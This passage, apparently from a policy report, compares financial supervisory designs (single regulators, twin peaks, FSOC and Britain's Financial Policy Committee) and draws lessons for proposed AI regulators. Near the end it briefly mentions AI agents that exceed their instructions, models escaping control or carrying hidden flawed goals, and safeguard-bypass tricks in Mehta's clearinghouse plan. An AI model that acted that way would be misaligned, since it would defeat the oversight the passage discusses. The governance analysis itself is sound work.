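| A single regulator | 1 | 1.00 |

Squaring the shares gives large agencies more weight, so the index rises as powers become more concentrated. The index does not measure whether powers are divided sensibly. Twin peaks, for example, scores 0.50 on this version, slightly less than a country where one agency covers banks and insurers and another covers securities. Britain before the crisis scores a perfect 1, because the gap between the FSA and the Bank of England was not a division between sectors.

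Masciandaro and colleagues found that countries with more consolidated supervision were less resilient. They found no significant relationship between resilience and an index of the central bank's share in supervision.

The study's other results are a reason for caution. Countries with more independent and accountable supervisors, better public-sector governance or more liberalised finance also did worse, according to Todesco's summary, *Financial Supervision and Central Banking*. Accountable supervisors and competent governments are unlikely to cause recessions. These features are common in rich, open countries with large financial sectors, which were badly exposed to this crisis. Consolidated supervision may simply be another feature of the same countries.

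That would also explain why, as Todesco notes, several studies from before 2007 found some evidence, though weak, that unified supervision was good for stability. Many of the countries that looked stable during the boom suffered the most in the crash.

Masciandaro and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet identified the conditions under which a particular design reliably gives good results. In an earlier version, Quintyn, Vega Pansini and Masciandaro (2011), in *The Economic Crisis*, explored whether separate institutions for system-wide and firm-level supervision could act as a check on each other. The idea is reasonable and fits the British experience, but the comparison of 102 countries did not test it.

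### What other cross-country studies found

*A Cross-Country Analysis of the Bank Supervisory Framework and Bank Performance* (Barth, Nolle, Phumiwasana and Yago, 2002) examined banks in 55 countries and found that the structure of supervision had at most a weak influence on bank performance, measured mainly by profits. Profit is a doubtful measure of good supervision, since a bank that takes large risks can be very profitable until it fails.

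Other studies examine whether the central bank should supervise banks, since the boundary between central bank and supervisor was the one that failed in Britain. *Who Should Supervise?* (Eichengreen and Dincer, 2011) used data on 140 countries from 1998 to 2010. It found that countries with an independent supervisor outside the central bank had fewer bad loans relative to the size of their economies and, more tentatively, fewer banking crises. On those two measures, the evidence favors Britain's decision to take supervision away from the Bank of England.

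In *The architecture of supervision*, a paper for the European Central Bank, Ampudia, Beck and colleagues (2019) lean instead towards combining central banking with bank supervision. They argue that a central bank that also supervises has better information when it decides whether to lend to a bank in trouble. Britain needed that information in August 2007. Their data from a large set of countries support a weaker claim, that combining the two jobs is not associated with more instability, and they call this evidence "suggestive". The European Central Bank had an interest in the answer because it had taken on bank supervision in 2014.

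Ampudia and colleagues use "integrated" to describe a structure in which the central bank also supervises banks, while Čihák and Podpiera use it for an agency that covers several sectors. A country can have either without the other, so evidence for one does not support the other.

Since 2020 researchers seem to have paid more attention to the independence of supervisors than to their number. In a Bank of England working paper, *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*, Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020) found that reforms giving supervisors more independence were associated with fewer bad loans. This is hard to reconcile with the negative result for governance in the 102-country study, unless the kind of country studied explains that result. No later study seems to have repeated the comparison of single and divided regulators on the same scale.

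### Why these comparisons don't settle causation

Suppose supervisory architecture has no effect, and a crisis cuts output by 6% in ten financial centres and by 2% in ten other countries. Suppose also that eight of the financial centres have a single regulator, but only two of the other countries do.

| | Single regulator | Several regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Financial centres (output falls 6%) | 8 | 2 |
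| Other countries (output falls 2%) | 2 | 8 |
| Average fall in output | 5.2% | 2.8% |

The countries with a single regulator appear to do almost twice as badly, even though having a single regulator made no difference. A researcher can correct for this by comparing financial centres only with each other, but that requires a good measure of each country's exposure. Many of the exposures that mattered in 2008, such as banks' holdings of American mortgage securities, were poorly understood at the time.

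A country's financial system also influences its choice of architecture. Large groups that combine banking and insurance give a government a reason to merge its regulators. Several Scandinavian countries merged theirs after banking crises. The central bank's existing role can affect the choice too. In 2008 the central bank was the main bank supervisor in 61 of 76 countries with sectoral or mixed supervision, but had a central role in only 5 of the 26 with a single regulator or twin peaks.

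The study of American state and federal examiners avoided this problem because the examiners alternated on a fixed schedule, but no country alternates between one regulator and three. Comparing 102 countries in 2008 and 2009 also provides much less evidence than 102 independent cases would, because they all went through the same crisis. A different shock, such as a collapse in commodity prices, could have hit a different set of countries hardest and reversed the result.

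Norway and Iceland both had single regulators. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed within days of each other in October 2008, while Norway had a mild recession. The statistics therefore don't show that single regulators do harm, but they make it hard to argue that merging regulators protects a country from a crisis. Premise 4 would require that claim to be true if the proposed remedy were a merged agency.

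### Three proposals for an AI regulator in the Commerce Department

Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None was law on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), which describes how they differ:

| | Form | Distinctive features |
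|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill by Representative Lori Trahan, since revised | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal by Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

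Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The FRONTIER Act has the longest documentary record. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, it grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier. The July version covered any developer that had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. California's law uses the same threshold.

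The July version also let the government suspend a model's development, not just its release. It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Transformer reports that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. A separate Senate draft would override them, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

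### What the FSA's record suggests about these proposals

A single regulator would fill the most important gap in American oversight, the lack of general authority over AI developers. Nothing in the British record is evidence against granting that authority. The FSA's experience is more useful as a guide to what can go wrong once a regulator has it.

The new office would have a boundary with every sector regulator. Its staff would know the models, while health and banking regulators would know which hospitals and banks relied on them. Suppose the office found a serious flaw in a widely used model. Blocking the model might protect some patients but leave some hospitals without a system they needed that day. Someone would have to decide quickly, using information from several agencies. Britain's authorities took days to announce a loan even though they had a standing committee for financial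 emergencies.

Boundaries could also form inside the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISI's model testers and the export-control office. The earlier discussion draft of the FRONTIER Act gave CAISI's director many of the new regulator's duties. The July version gave them to a new under secretary and did not mention CAISI, as the blog post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. If the testers and the regulator ended up in separate offices, each could assume that the other was following up a worrying result.

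The same version let the Commerce Secretary appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote, which the department's other under secretaries need. An official who depends on one politician may find it hard to block a product from a major American company, especially in a department that also promotes American business. The FSA faced a milder form of this pressure because the law required it to consider Britain's competitive position.

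Conduct work is less likely to crowd out safety work under these proposals, because they concentrate on the most advanced models and leave most everyday consumer complaints to other agencies. Having fewer firms to supervise also makes the job more manageable. The FSA supervised thousands of firms and had three people permanently assigned to Northern Rock. If Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that only five to ten American companies work at the frontier, an AI regulator could give each of them a full team.

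The SAFE AI Act would go further and put evaluators inside the companies, which should prevent contact as infrequent as the FSA's eight meetings in two and a half years. But American bank examiners were already working inside the largest banks before 2008, so access alone is not enough, and evaluators also need managers who will act on what they report.

The revised FRONTIER Act has a different weakness in that it would let the government block a dangerous model without setting binding standards for what a safe one must do. Officials would have to decide case by case when to step in. The FSA had similar freedom with Northern Rock, and its auditors found that its procedures had not prompted it to reconsider how closely to supervise the bank, even as the bank's business became riskier.

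## Twin peaks: one body for safety, another for conduct

Michael Taylor, a former policy adviser at the Bank of England, warned in 1995 that a single financial regulator would probably neglect one of its two main jobs, keeping firms sound and policing their conduct. His pamphlet, *Twin Peaks*, proposed giving each job to its own regulator. Britain set up a single regulator anyway, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), and its chairman, Adair Turner, later conceded that the FSA had favoured conduct work. Australia adopted Taylor's model in 1998, and the Netherlands, Britain and South Africa followed. Their experience suggests that Taylor identified a real danger, but that a regulator with only one job can also fail at it.

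### Why Taylor wanted two regulators

Taylor and the FSA's supporters both wanted to merge Britain's nine financial regulators, because banks were merging with insurers and stockbrokers while each regulator mostly dealt with one kind of business. Taylor (2009), in *The Road from "Twin Peaks"*, explains why merging them into one went too far.

The argument for two bodies begins with the claim that their objectives can conflict. Godwin and Schmulow, in *The Genealogy and Topography of Twin Peaks*, quote a British parliamentary committee's example of a failing bank. Keeping it open may be better for its customers, while closing it may be better for financial stability.

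The two jobs also need different skills. Conduct supervisors are often lawyers, who judge whether a firm has followed the rules, while prudential supervisors are more often economists, who try to judge whether it will fail. A House of Lords committee thought that one of these cultures would come to dominate any agency that contained both.

Taylor expected conduct to take priority over safety, because politicians care more about conduct until a bank fails. The results of conduct regulation are also easier to measure, since prudential supervisors work in private and their success consists of failures that don't happen.

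So each objective should have its own agency, with a clear remit and no other agency to blame for failures. According to Schmulow's *Financial Regulatory Governance in South Africa* (2017), Taylor wanted the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, to settle any conflict between the two agencies' aims.

Clive Briault, an FSA official, made the best objection. He argued that both kinds of supervisor have to judge a firm's senior managers and internal controls, so two agencies would partly duplicate each other's work. Other critics added that the two aims align in the long run, because customers need sound firms. Taylor replied that the FSA had contacted Northern Rock many times about treating customers fairly, and that none of this contact had exposed the bank's dangerous strategy. His reply is a good answer to Briault, but it doesn't prove that a separate prudential agency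 would have paid closer attention. Turner supported twin peaks "in theory" but thought Britain could have had many of its benefits without breaking up the FSA, according to Risk.net's *Lord Turner*.

Britain's choice of a single regulator in 1997 had little to do with this debate. The Treasury had secured parliamentary time for only one major bill, and ministers wanted to use it to make the Bank of England independent. The head of the insurers' trade association later said that ministers took the opportunity to remove bank supervision from the Bank in the same bill. The Bank, which had opposed twin peaks because it wanted to keep supervising banks, lost that role to the FSA.

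### The countries that adopted it

Australia's Wallis inquiry, a government review of the financial system, recommended the model in March 1997. The new prudential authority, APRA, replaced eleven regulators.

| | Began | Prudential body | Conduct body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1998 | Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), separate from the central bank | Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) |
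| Netherlands | 2002 | The central bank | Authority for the Financial Markets |
| Britain | 2013 | Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), at first a subsidiary of the Bank of England and now part of it | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) |
| South Africa | 2018 | Prudential Authority, a separate legal body inside the central bank | Financial Sector Conduct Authority |

Belgium and New Zealand also use the model. Margulies writes in *Financial regulators* that Jamaica has been moving towards it since January 2023, when a brokerage reported that someone had stolen almost $20 million from its clients, including about $13 million from the sprinter Usain Bolt.

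Most of these countries put the prudential body inside the central bank, which then has the information it needs for emergency lending. But a central bank responsible for the health of banks may be tempted to keep interest rates low to protect them. Australia avoids this by keeping APRA separate. Having two regulators also means that some firms must follow two rule books, as around 2,000 British firms did when the new system began.

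Britain does not fully separate the two roles, because the FCA is also the prudential supervisor of the many smaller firms that the PRA does not cover. One FCA-regulated firm, London Capital & Finance, sold risky "mini-bonds" to about 11,600 people and failed in January 2019 owing them some £237 million. The former judge Elizabeth Gloster found in a 2020 inquiry that the FCA had not looked at the firm's business as a whole. Issuing the bonds was outside the regulatory perimeter, and FCA staff had paid too little attention to that part of the business.

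South Africa provides the weakest test of the twin peaks model. Insiders looted VBS Mutual Bank, but the authorities took control of it three weeks before the new regulators opened in April 2018. The country has not had a banking crisis on the scale of 2008 since then.

### An insurer that APRA did not stop

HIH, Australia's second-largest insurance company, collapsed on 15 March 2001 with a shortfall of at least A$3.6 billion. It had set aside far too little money for claims. APRA had supervised it for less than three years.

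A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, found that APRA could have detected the danger early. Throughout 2000 and 2001, APRA "missed every opportunity to act upon the warning signs", according to a passage quoted in *Twin Peaks* (Schmulow, 2016). Its supervisors had identified problems but had not reported them to senior enough staff. APRA later blamed its own light-touch culture.

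APRA mainly failed to use the authority it had, and some information was divided inside the agency, much like the FSA's failure with Northern Rock. But APRA neglected prudential supervision even though it had no conduct work to distract it, so competition between prudential and conduct work can't be the whole explanation for the FSA's failure. APRA was new and had to combine the work of eleven regulators, which may excuse part of what went wrong.

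In 2002 APRA introduced a scoring system to make its supervisors respond more firmly. They rate each firm's likelihood of failure on a five-step scale and the damage its failure would do on a four-step scale. Firms with worse ratings get more aggressive supervision. Schmulow criticises the system for not formally assessing industry-wide risks, which means it does little about exposures that firms share.

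### Why Australia had a mild 2008

No large Australian bank failed in 2008 and the country avoided a recession, which greatly improved the model's reputation abroad. The Reserve Bank of Australia, the central bank, partly credits cooperation among the country's regulators. They met regularly, and central bank staff who first noticed banks running short of cash could quickly tell the supervisors.

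Others think architecture had little to do with it. Schmulow lists several rival explanations, even though he favours twin peaks:

- Australian banks held few of the mortgage securities that ruined banks elsewhere. One ANZ executive said the bank had seen problems in trading markets and stayed out.
- They lent mostly at home, had plenty of deposits, and faced restrictions on their mortgage lending.
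- The government spent heavily to support the economy, and the country was lucky.

Schmulow also mentions a claim that the banks did not rely on wholesale funding (money borrowed from financial markets). That claim is doubtful, because the government had to guarantee such borrowing in October 2008. The guarantee and China's demand for Australian minerals are themselves rival explanations.

APRA may well deserve credit for limiting risky mortgages, but a single regulator could have done the same. The academic Pat McConnell doubted that APRA had been especially strict. Only 16 of 160 press statements it had issued since the start of 2008 were about action against firms. That could mean that APRA was lax, that it preferred to work in private, or that Australian banks were behaving well.

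### The Dutch rescues

The Netherlands entered the crisis with the same model and did much worse. Dutch banks' foreign claims exceeded 300% of the country's annual output, compared with a European average of 135%. Their exposure to the United States was the highest in Europe, at 66% of output.

The government bought the Dutch parts of Fortis, including ABN AMRO, for €16.8 billion and put €10 billion into ING. In 2013 it nationalised another group, SNS Reaal, at a cost of €3.7 billion. The Dutch central bank, the prudential supervisor, concluded that its methods had fallen short and that the trend towards lighter supervision had "gone too far".

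Schmulow argues that the Dutch would in all likelihood have fared worse under any other model. No one can check this, and the same defence would work for any architecture that failed. A comparison with Australia is more useful. The two countries had the same model but very different crises, and their banks had taken very different risks.

The failure of DSB Bank, a smaller Dutch case, shows how conduct can become a prudential problem. The bank had sold customers expensive insurance along with their mortgages. In October 2009 a campaigner for those customers went on television and urged savers to withdraw their money, and the bank was bankrupt within three weeks. A conduct authority that had stopped the sales years earlier might have done more for the bank's soundness than another check on its capital.

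### The Hayne Royal Commission

Whistle-blowers sent ASIC, Australia's conduct regulator, evidence of forgery and fraud by financial advisers at the Commonwealth Bank. Schmulow reports that ASIC did not investigate for more than 18 months and that the problem continued until the press and the Senate took it up.

A Royal Commission under the former judge Kenneth Hayne examined misconduct across the industry in 2018. It heard that banks and advice firms had charged customers for advice they never received, in some cases after the customer had died. Hayne observed in his interim report that ASIC rarely took misconduct to court and that APRA never did. ASIC usually negotiated a remedy with the firm.

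ASIC had evidence and legal powers, so this is another case of unused authority. The case fits poorly with Taylor's theory because ASIC had no prudential duties to compete with its conduct work, though it did have plenty of other work, including enforcing company law and overseeing the stock market. Writing before Hayne, Schmulow concluded that Australia's regulators failed because of a weak enforcement culture, not confusion about their objectives.

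Hayne's final report, in 2019, nevertheless recommended keeping twin peaks and changing how the two regulators worked. It said ASIC should begin each case by asking whether a court should decide it. It also called for a law requiring the regulators to cooperate and for a new body to assess them both, which the government set up in 2021.

Singapore, by contrast, has a single regulator, which is also the central bank. In *The four methods of financial system regulation*, Schmulow calls this structure sub-optimal but the regulator exceptionally effective. When the bank DBS had a seven-hour cash-machine outage, mostly before opening time, the regulator made it hold another S$230 million in capital. Strictness probably matters more than the number of agencies if one strict agency can outperform two lenient ones.

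### Who decides when a fine could sink a firm

Suppose a conduct authority finds that an insurer has mis-sold policies and wants to fine it £150 million. The insurer has £500 million of capital and must hold at least £400 million. The fine would leave it £50 million below that minimum, and could make it less able to pay the customers it had mistreated.

In Taylor's original plan, the finance minister would settle disputes between the two regulators. In Britain, the Bank of England, as the prudential authority, can stop the FCA from taking action likely to threaten the stability of the financial system. That test is hard to meet. A £50 million shortfall at one insurer would hardly meet it, so the FCA could go ahead and the Bank would have to press the insurer to raise more capital. If the firm were one of the country's largest banks, the Bank could stop the FCA. The Treasury can also settle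 some boundaries in advance by ordering one regulator to take the lead on a particular matter. It must put a draft of the order before Parliament, except in urgent cases.

Australia has no such veto. Under its law, APRA should consider the desirability of coordinating with other agencies, and the agencies work out the details themselves in memoranda and regular meetings. Officials told Schmulow and a colleague that stricter rules would have stifled this flexibility, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. In 2020 Parliament passed a law creating the duty to cooperate that Hayne wanted.

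British banks eventually paid about £38 billion in compensation for mis-selling payment protection insurance, which many borrowers had not needed or could never have claimed on. The Bank of England's stress tests of the big banks have since included estimates of future misconduct costs, so the prudential authority can prepare for these costs before the conduct authority imposes them.

The British veto lets the prudential regulator overrule the conduct regulator when stability is at stake. Otherwise the two are equals, as supporters of twin peaks describe them. This ranking is reasonable, since the collapse of a large bank can hurt far more people than its bad sales practices, and setting it out in a public law is better than leaving it to officials' habits.

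### Two objectives for AI

No one seems to have published a twin-peaks proposal for AI. *New rules* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on the regulation of finance, medicines and carbon emissions. *Seeing the full picture* proposes an "integrated" model meant to connect future AI rules with the many laws that already apply. The split below only illustrates how Taylor's idea might work.

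A safety authority would assess whether a model, or the way a company handles it, could cause serious harm. It would cover risks such as dangerous capabilities, stolen models and AI agents that exceed their instructions. A conduct authority would assess whether companies treat the people affected by AI fairly and lawfully. It would deal with misleading claims, discrimination, compensation and misuse of personal data.

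Both authorities would need power over developers and deployers. The safety authority would handle a hospital that switched off a model's safeguards, and the conduct authority would handle a developer that misled users of its own chatbot. Limiting the safety authority to developers and the conduct authority to deployers would divide oversight by type of company, which is a different regulatory model.

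Taylor's point about politics applies well to AI. People complain every week about biased hiring tools and wrong answers, but a dangerous capability causes no complaints until somebody uses it. An agency responsible for both would have an incentive to keep postponing its work on dangerous capabilities. The three proposals in Congress leave most consumer complaints to other agencies. Under them, the Federal Trade Commission could act as a rough conduct authority, although its powers over unfair practices do not cover banks or most non-profit organisations, including many hospitals.

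The claim that the two objectives are distinct applies less well to AI. A bank's solvency is clearly different from its honesty with customers, but both AI authorities would be trying to prevent harm to people, so the same case would often fall under both.

### Bad medical advice and a model that finds software flaws

If a chatbot answers 10 million medical questions a week and recommends a dangerous drug dose once in every 10,000 answers, it gives 1,000 dangerous answers a week. The safety authority would ask why the model makes the mistake and whether the developer can fix it. The conduct authority would ask whether the company had advertised the chatbot as a substitute for a doctor, whether the errors mostly affected people writing in certain languages, and who should compensate the patients.

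The two authorities could easily disagree. The safety authority might want the chatbot to refuse all questions about doses until the developer had a fix. The conduct authority might object that this would take useful answers away from people who can't afford a doctor. Neither authority would know as much about medicines as the health regulator, so a twin-peaks system would still need a third agency's help to decide.

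A model like Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit flaws in software used in every sector, is a simpler case. It may be dangerous even if its developer treats every customer fairly, so the safety authority would clearly be in charge, with the power to test the model and restrict its release. Twin peaks would improve on the current British and American arrangements here, but only because the regulator would have authority over developers, and a single AI regulator with the same powers would do just as well.

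The conduct authority would have questions even about this model. British banks waited months for access to Mythos while large American banks were already using it, which could be a matter of fair treatment. The two authorities could also disagree about secrecy. If the model found a flaw in hospital software, the safety authority would want it kept secret until engineers had repaired it, while the conduct authority might want patients told at once that their records were exposed. Financial supervisors have the same argument about disclosing that a bank is short of cash.

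### Why the EU's division is not twin peaks

The EU's AI Act also divides supervision in two, but the AI Office and the national authorities each deal with both objectives:

| | Safety | Fair and lawful treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office: developers of the most capable models must reduce serious risks | AI Office: developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data |
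| Systems in use | National authorities: a diagnostic tool must be accurate and reliable | National authorities: a hiring tool's makers must check its data for bias |

The EU assigns a different supervisor to each row of this table, while twin peaks would assign one to each column. Other countries may also divide AI regulators by what they oversee. The technology scholar Taylor Owen told a Canadian parliamentary committee to expect regulators "more targeted at the types of AI they oversee" and at particular sectors, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

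The choice affects who takes charge when something goes wrong. If a hospital's assistant recommended a dangerous dose, the responsible European authority would depend on whether the fault lay in the underlying model or in the hospital's system, which investigators might not know for weeks. Under twin peaks, the safety authority could start work on the first day and investigate both the model and the system. The EU's approach makes it easier to build technical expertise, because the people who examine a model for dangerous capabilities can work alongside those who check its training data. But when safety and fairness conflict over the same model, the AI Office has to resolve the conflict internally, as the FSA did.

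## Councils that watch the whole system

Most countries kept their regulators after 2008 and gave another body the job of watching the whole financial system. This addresses the narrower version of premise 1, that before the crisis nobody was responsible for adding up the risks different firms were taking. The United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), and Britain created the Financial Policy Committee inside the Bank of England. Three shocks since 2021 have tested this approach. In two of them, officials had known about the general danger for years, but the authorities still needed emergency measures.

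### How the two councils work

| | FSOC (United States) | Financial Policy Committee (Britain) |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Treasury Secretary | Governor of the Bank of England |
| Members | Ten with votes: the heads of nine departments and agencies, and an independent insurance expert. Five advisers without votes | Normally thirteen: six Bank officials, five outside experts, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and a Treasury official without a vote |
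| Information | Data from member agencies and from the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury unit that can subpoena financial firms | Mostly the Bank's own data, including its records as prudential supervisor |
| What it can order | Federal Reserve supervision of a particular non-bank financial company; extra regulation of payment and clearing systems | Capital requirements for particular kinds of lending, limits on banks' total borrowing, limits on mortgages |
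| What it can recommend | New rules, to the agencies that regulate finance | Almost anything, to the financial regulators and other bodies |

The British committee can order the prudential and conduct regulators to act, and they must comply, but only on the subjects listed in the Bank of England's *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*. On other matters, the two regulators can refuse a "comply or explain" recommendation if they publicly explain why, according to the Bank's guide *Financial Policy Committee*.

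If both councils thought banks were making too many risky mortgages, the British one could order a limit, while FSOC could only recommend one, and the agencies could decline if they explained why in writing. FSOC's members also run the agencies whose rules they would be criticising, and its chair is a politician who usually changes with the president. The British committee is better protected from both problems, but half its voting members work for the Bank of England, so it may miss the same risks the Bank does.

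FSOC has an unusually wide remit. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the law requires it to identify risks to financial stability from large financial companies and also those that "could arise outside the financial services marketplace". Its budget is modest, at $9.3 million for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

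### AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife

FSOC's strongest power is designation, which puts a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter prudential standards. Two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair, must agree that the company's distress or activities could threaten American financial stability. After AIG's collapse, Congress wanted a way to put companies like AIG under a stronger supervisor than the one they had chosen.

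In 2013 FSOC designated the insurers AIG and Prudential Financial, along with GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. It designated the insurer MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal court cancelled its designation. According to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), the court found that the Council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into serious trouble, had not adequately specified and quantified how that trouble would threaten the financial system, and had not considered what designation would cost the company.

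The court had a good point that a government that puts a company under bank-style supervision should be able to explain who would be hurt if the company failed. But requiring an estimate of how likely failure is makes less sense after 2008. AIG's own models showed losses on its swaps as a remote possibility until June 2007, so an estimate made in 2006 would probably have been very low.

Cost-benefit analysis runs into the same difficulty. Suppose designation costs a company $200 million a year and halves its chance of failing, and its failure would cost the economy $200 billion. Designation is then worthwhile if the company's yearly chance of failure without it is above 0.2%, or one failure in 500 years. The decision therefore depends on whether the risk is, say, 0.1% or 0.4%, and no one has enough data to tell the two apart.

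GE Capital's case suggests that designation can work. FSOC released the company in June 2016, after it had more than halved its assets and come to rely much less on short-term borrowing. General Electric had other reasons to shrink its finance business, but it had said publicly that it wanted to end the designation. FSOC released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, and has not designated a company since.

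### Three versions of the designation guidance

The law says little about how to choose companies for designation, so FSOC issues its own guidance, which has changed with the party in power:

| | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to fix the risky activity before designating a company | Yes | No such priority | Yes |
| Weigh costs against benefits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess how likely the company is to get into trouble | Yes | No | Yes |
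| What counts as a threat | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of finance's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

The 2026 version would also add an "off-ramp", under which FSOC would tell a company what it could do to avoid designation. FSOC could write to an agency about a risk and ask for a written plan by a set date. *Back to the Future* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, says the changes would lengthen and narrow the path to designation.

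All the voting members present on 25 March 2026 approved the proposal. One was Jonathan Gould, who heads the national bank regulator and had helped MetLife resist designation in 2014. According to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2026), he called that designation one of the worst abuses of government power he had seen in his career. Paul Atkins, the chairman of the securities regulator, thought designating such companies was a mistake in principle. FSOC was still working on the final version in mid-July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

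Supporters have a reasonable case, because designating one company lets its rivals sell the same products without the extra costs, a concern CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, welcomed the change in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), though its members would be among the companies spared.

But dealing with the activity first works only if some agency has power over it. No agency had power over AIG's swaps before 2008, so FSOC would have had no agency to send recommendations to. The proposal does allow designation when agencies cannot or do not deal with a risk. By then a company could have grown for years, and it could still try to avoid designation through the off-ramp.

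### Archegos, 2021

Archegos Capital Management invested the personal fortune of one trader, Bill Hwang. It bet on shares through swaps, under which a bank pays the client any gains on a share and charges the client for any losses. By March 2021 its positions exceeded $160 billion, backed by about $36 billion of its own money. When some of the shares fell, Archegos could not meet its banks' demands for cash. The banks lost more than $10 billion, about $5.5 billion of it at Credit Suisse.

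No regulator had seen Archegos's total positions. Each bank knew its own contracts with the firm, and Archegos misled the banks about the rest. Firms that manage one family's money did not have to register as investment advisers, and swaps did not count towards the holdings that large investors must disclose.

The main problem was that information was divided, but the authorities had also been slow to collect it. Dodd-Frank called for reports on such swaps in 2010, but they began only in November 2021. The Treasury Secretary revived FSOC's lapsed working group on hedge funds within a week of the collapse. More data still might not have been enough, since Credit Suisse's own risk managers had seen Archegos exceed its limits and the bank had not forced it to cut its positions.

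### Britain's pension funds, 2022

Many British pension schemes used "liability-driven investment" (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy long-term government bonds (gilts). Their value moves in line with the value of the pensions a scheme has promised to pay. Suppose a fund holds £100 of gilts and borrowed £50 to buy them. If gilts lose 30% of their value, the fund has £70 of gilts and still owes £50, so its assets exceed its debt by £20, down from £50. It must then raise more money from the pension schemes or sell gilts.

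In September 2022 the UK government announced large tax cuts. The interest rate on 30-year government bonds, known as gilts, rose by 1.6 percentage points in a few days, and their prices fell as a result. Fund managers told the Bank of England that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of gilts quickly, in a market that traded about £12 billion a day. Those sales would have pushed prices down further and forced more sales. On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of gilts a day. It had bought only £3.7 billion in total by 5 October, when its deputy governor explained the episode in a letter to Parliament (Cunliffe, 2022).

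In November 2018, the Financial Policy Committee had warned about borrowing by these funds. It checked whether the pension schemes that used derivatives most could meet demands for cash if interest rates suddenly rose by one percentage point. The Bank then worked with the Pensions Regulator on a survey of schemes. But the Bank had no direct power over the funds, their managers or the schemes. The Pensions Regulator oversaw the schemes, the FCA oversaw the managers, and most of the funds were based abroad.

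Missing authority is only part of the explanation. After the crisis, the committee advised the Pensions Regulator that funds should be able to withstand a rise of at least 2.5 points, according to IPE's *All Financial Policy Committee articles*. It could have given similar advice in 2018. The committee saw the danger but underestimated how bad it could get. Still, its original test was not obviously too weak, because one point was already more than three times the biggest daily rise on record.

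### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. As rates rose, the bonds lost value. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The government then guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the normal insurance limit.

The risk was well known. Wilkins (2024), who was a member of the British committee, notes that international bodies had warned in the late 2010s that a sharp rise in rates could cause financial stress. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation was publishing American banks' total unrealised losses on bonds, which were about $620 billion at the end of 2022. The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, later found in a review that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as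 many as similar banks. The review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they found.

The Federal Reserve had authority it was not using. A council such as FSOC could have urged it to act faster but could not have ordered it to.

Wilkins points out that the British committee had included rising interest rates in its bank stress tests since 2017. In its main 2022 test, the Federal Reserve assumed that rates would fall, and Silicon Valley Bank was not due to take part until 2024. Britain had no comparable failure of its own, although the Bank of England had to arrange a sale of Silicon Valley Bank's British arm over a weekend. The British tests cover only the largest banks, so they can't account for much of the soundness of smaller ones.

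### Mehta's clearinghouse for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for similar councils for AI. The plan covers the models that developers use internally. These models are often more capable than the ones developers sell and are subject to fewer rules.

A developer's staff, outside testers and government evaluators would tell a government clearinghouse about dangerous capabilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches, and hidden flaws in a model's goals or training. The clearinghouse would rank each report by severity and pass it to one of four expert groups, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would have agreed in advance on responses, such as cutting a model off from a network.

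The clearinghouse would also look for patterns across companies. If the same trick for bypassing safeguards worked at two developers within a reporting period, the clearinghouse would issue an alert. This part of the plan is closest to what a financial stability council does, and it directly addresses common exposure.

The companies whose failure would do the most damage would become "Systemically Important AI Institutions" and face stricter requirements than smaller developers. The name and idea come from the post-crisis rules for the world's most important banks.

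### How the blast-radius measure works

A bank must hold more capital if its assets are riskier. In Mehta's plan, a developer would have to do more testing and accept tighter controls if a model could do more damage. The measure of possible damage, or "blast radius", is called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

blast radius = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are numbers from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 for autonomy if it can act as freely as the most autonomous system in the industry, and 1 for reach if it could affect as many users and other systems as the most widely deployed model.

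Mehta works through the example of Model X, a research assistant that a developer uses internally:

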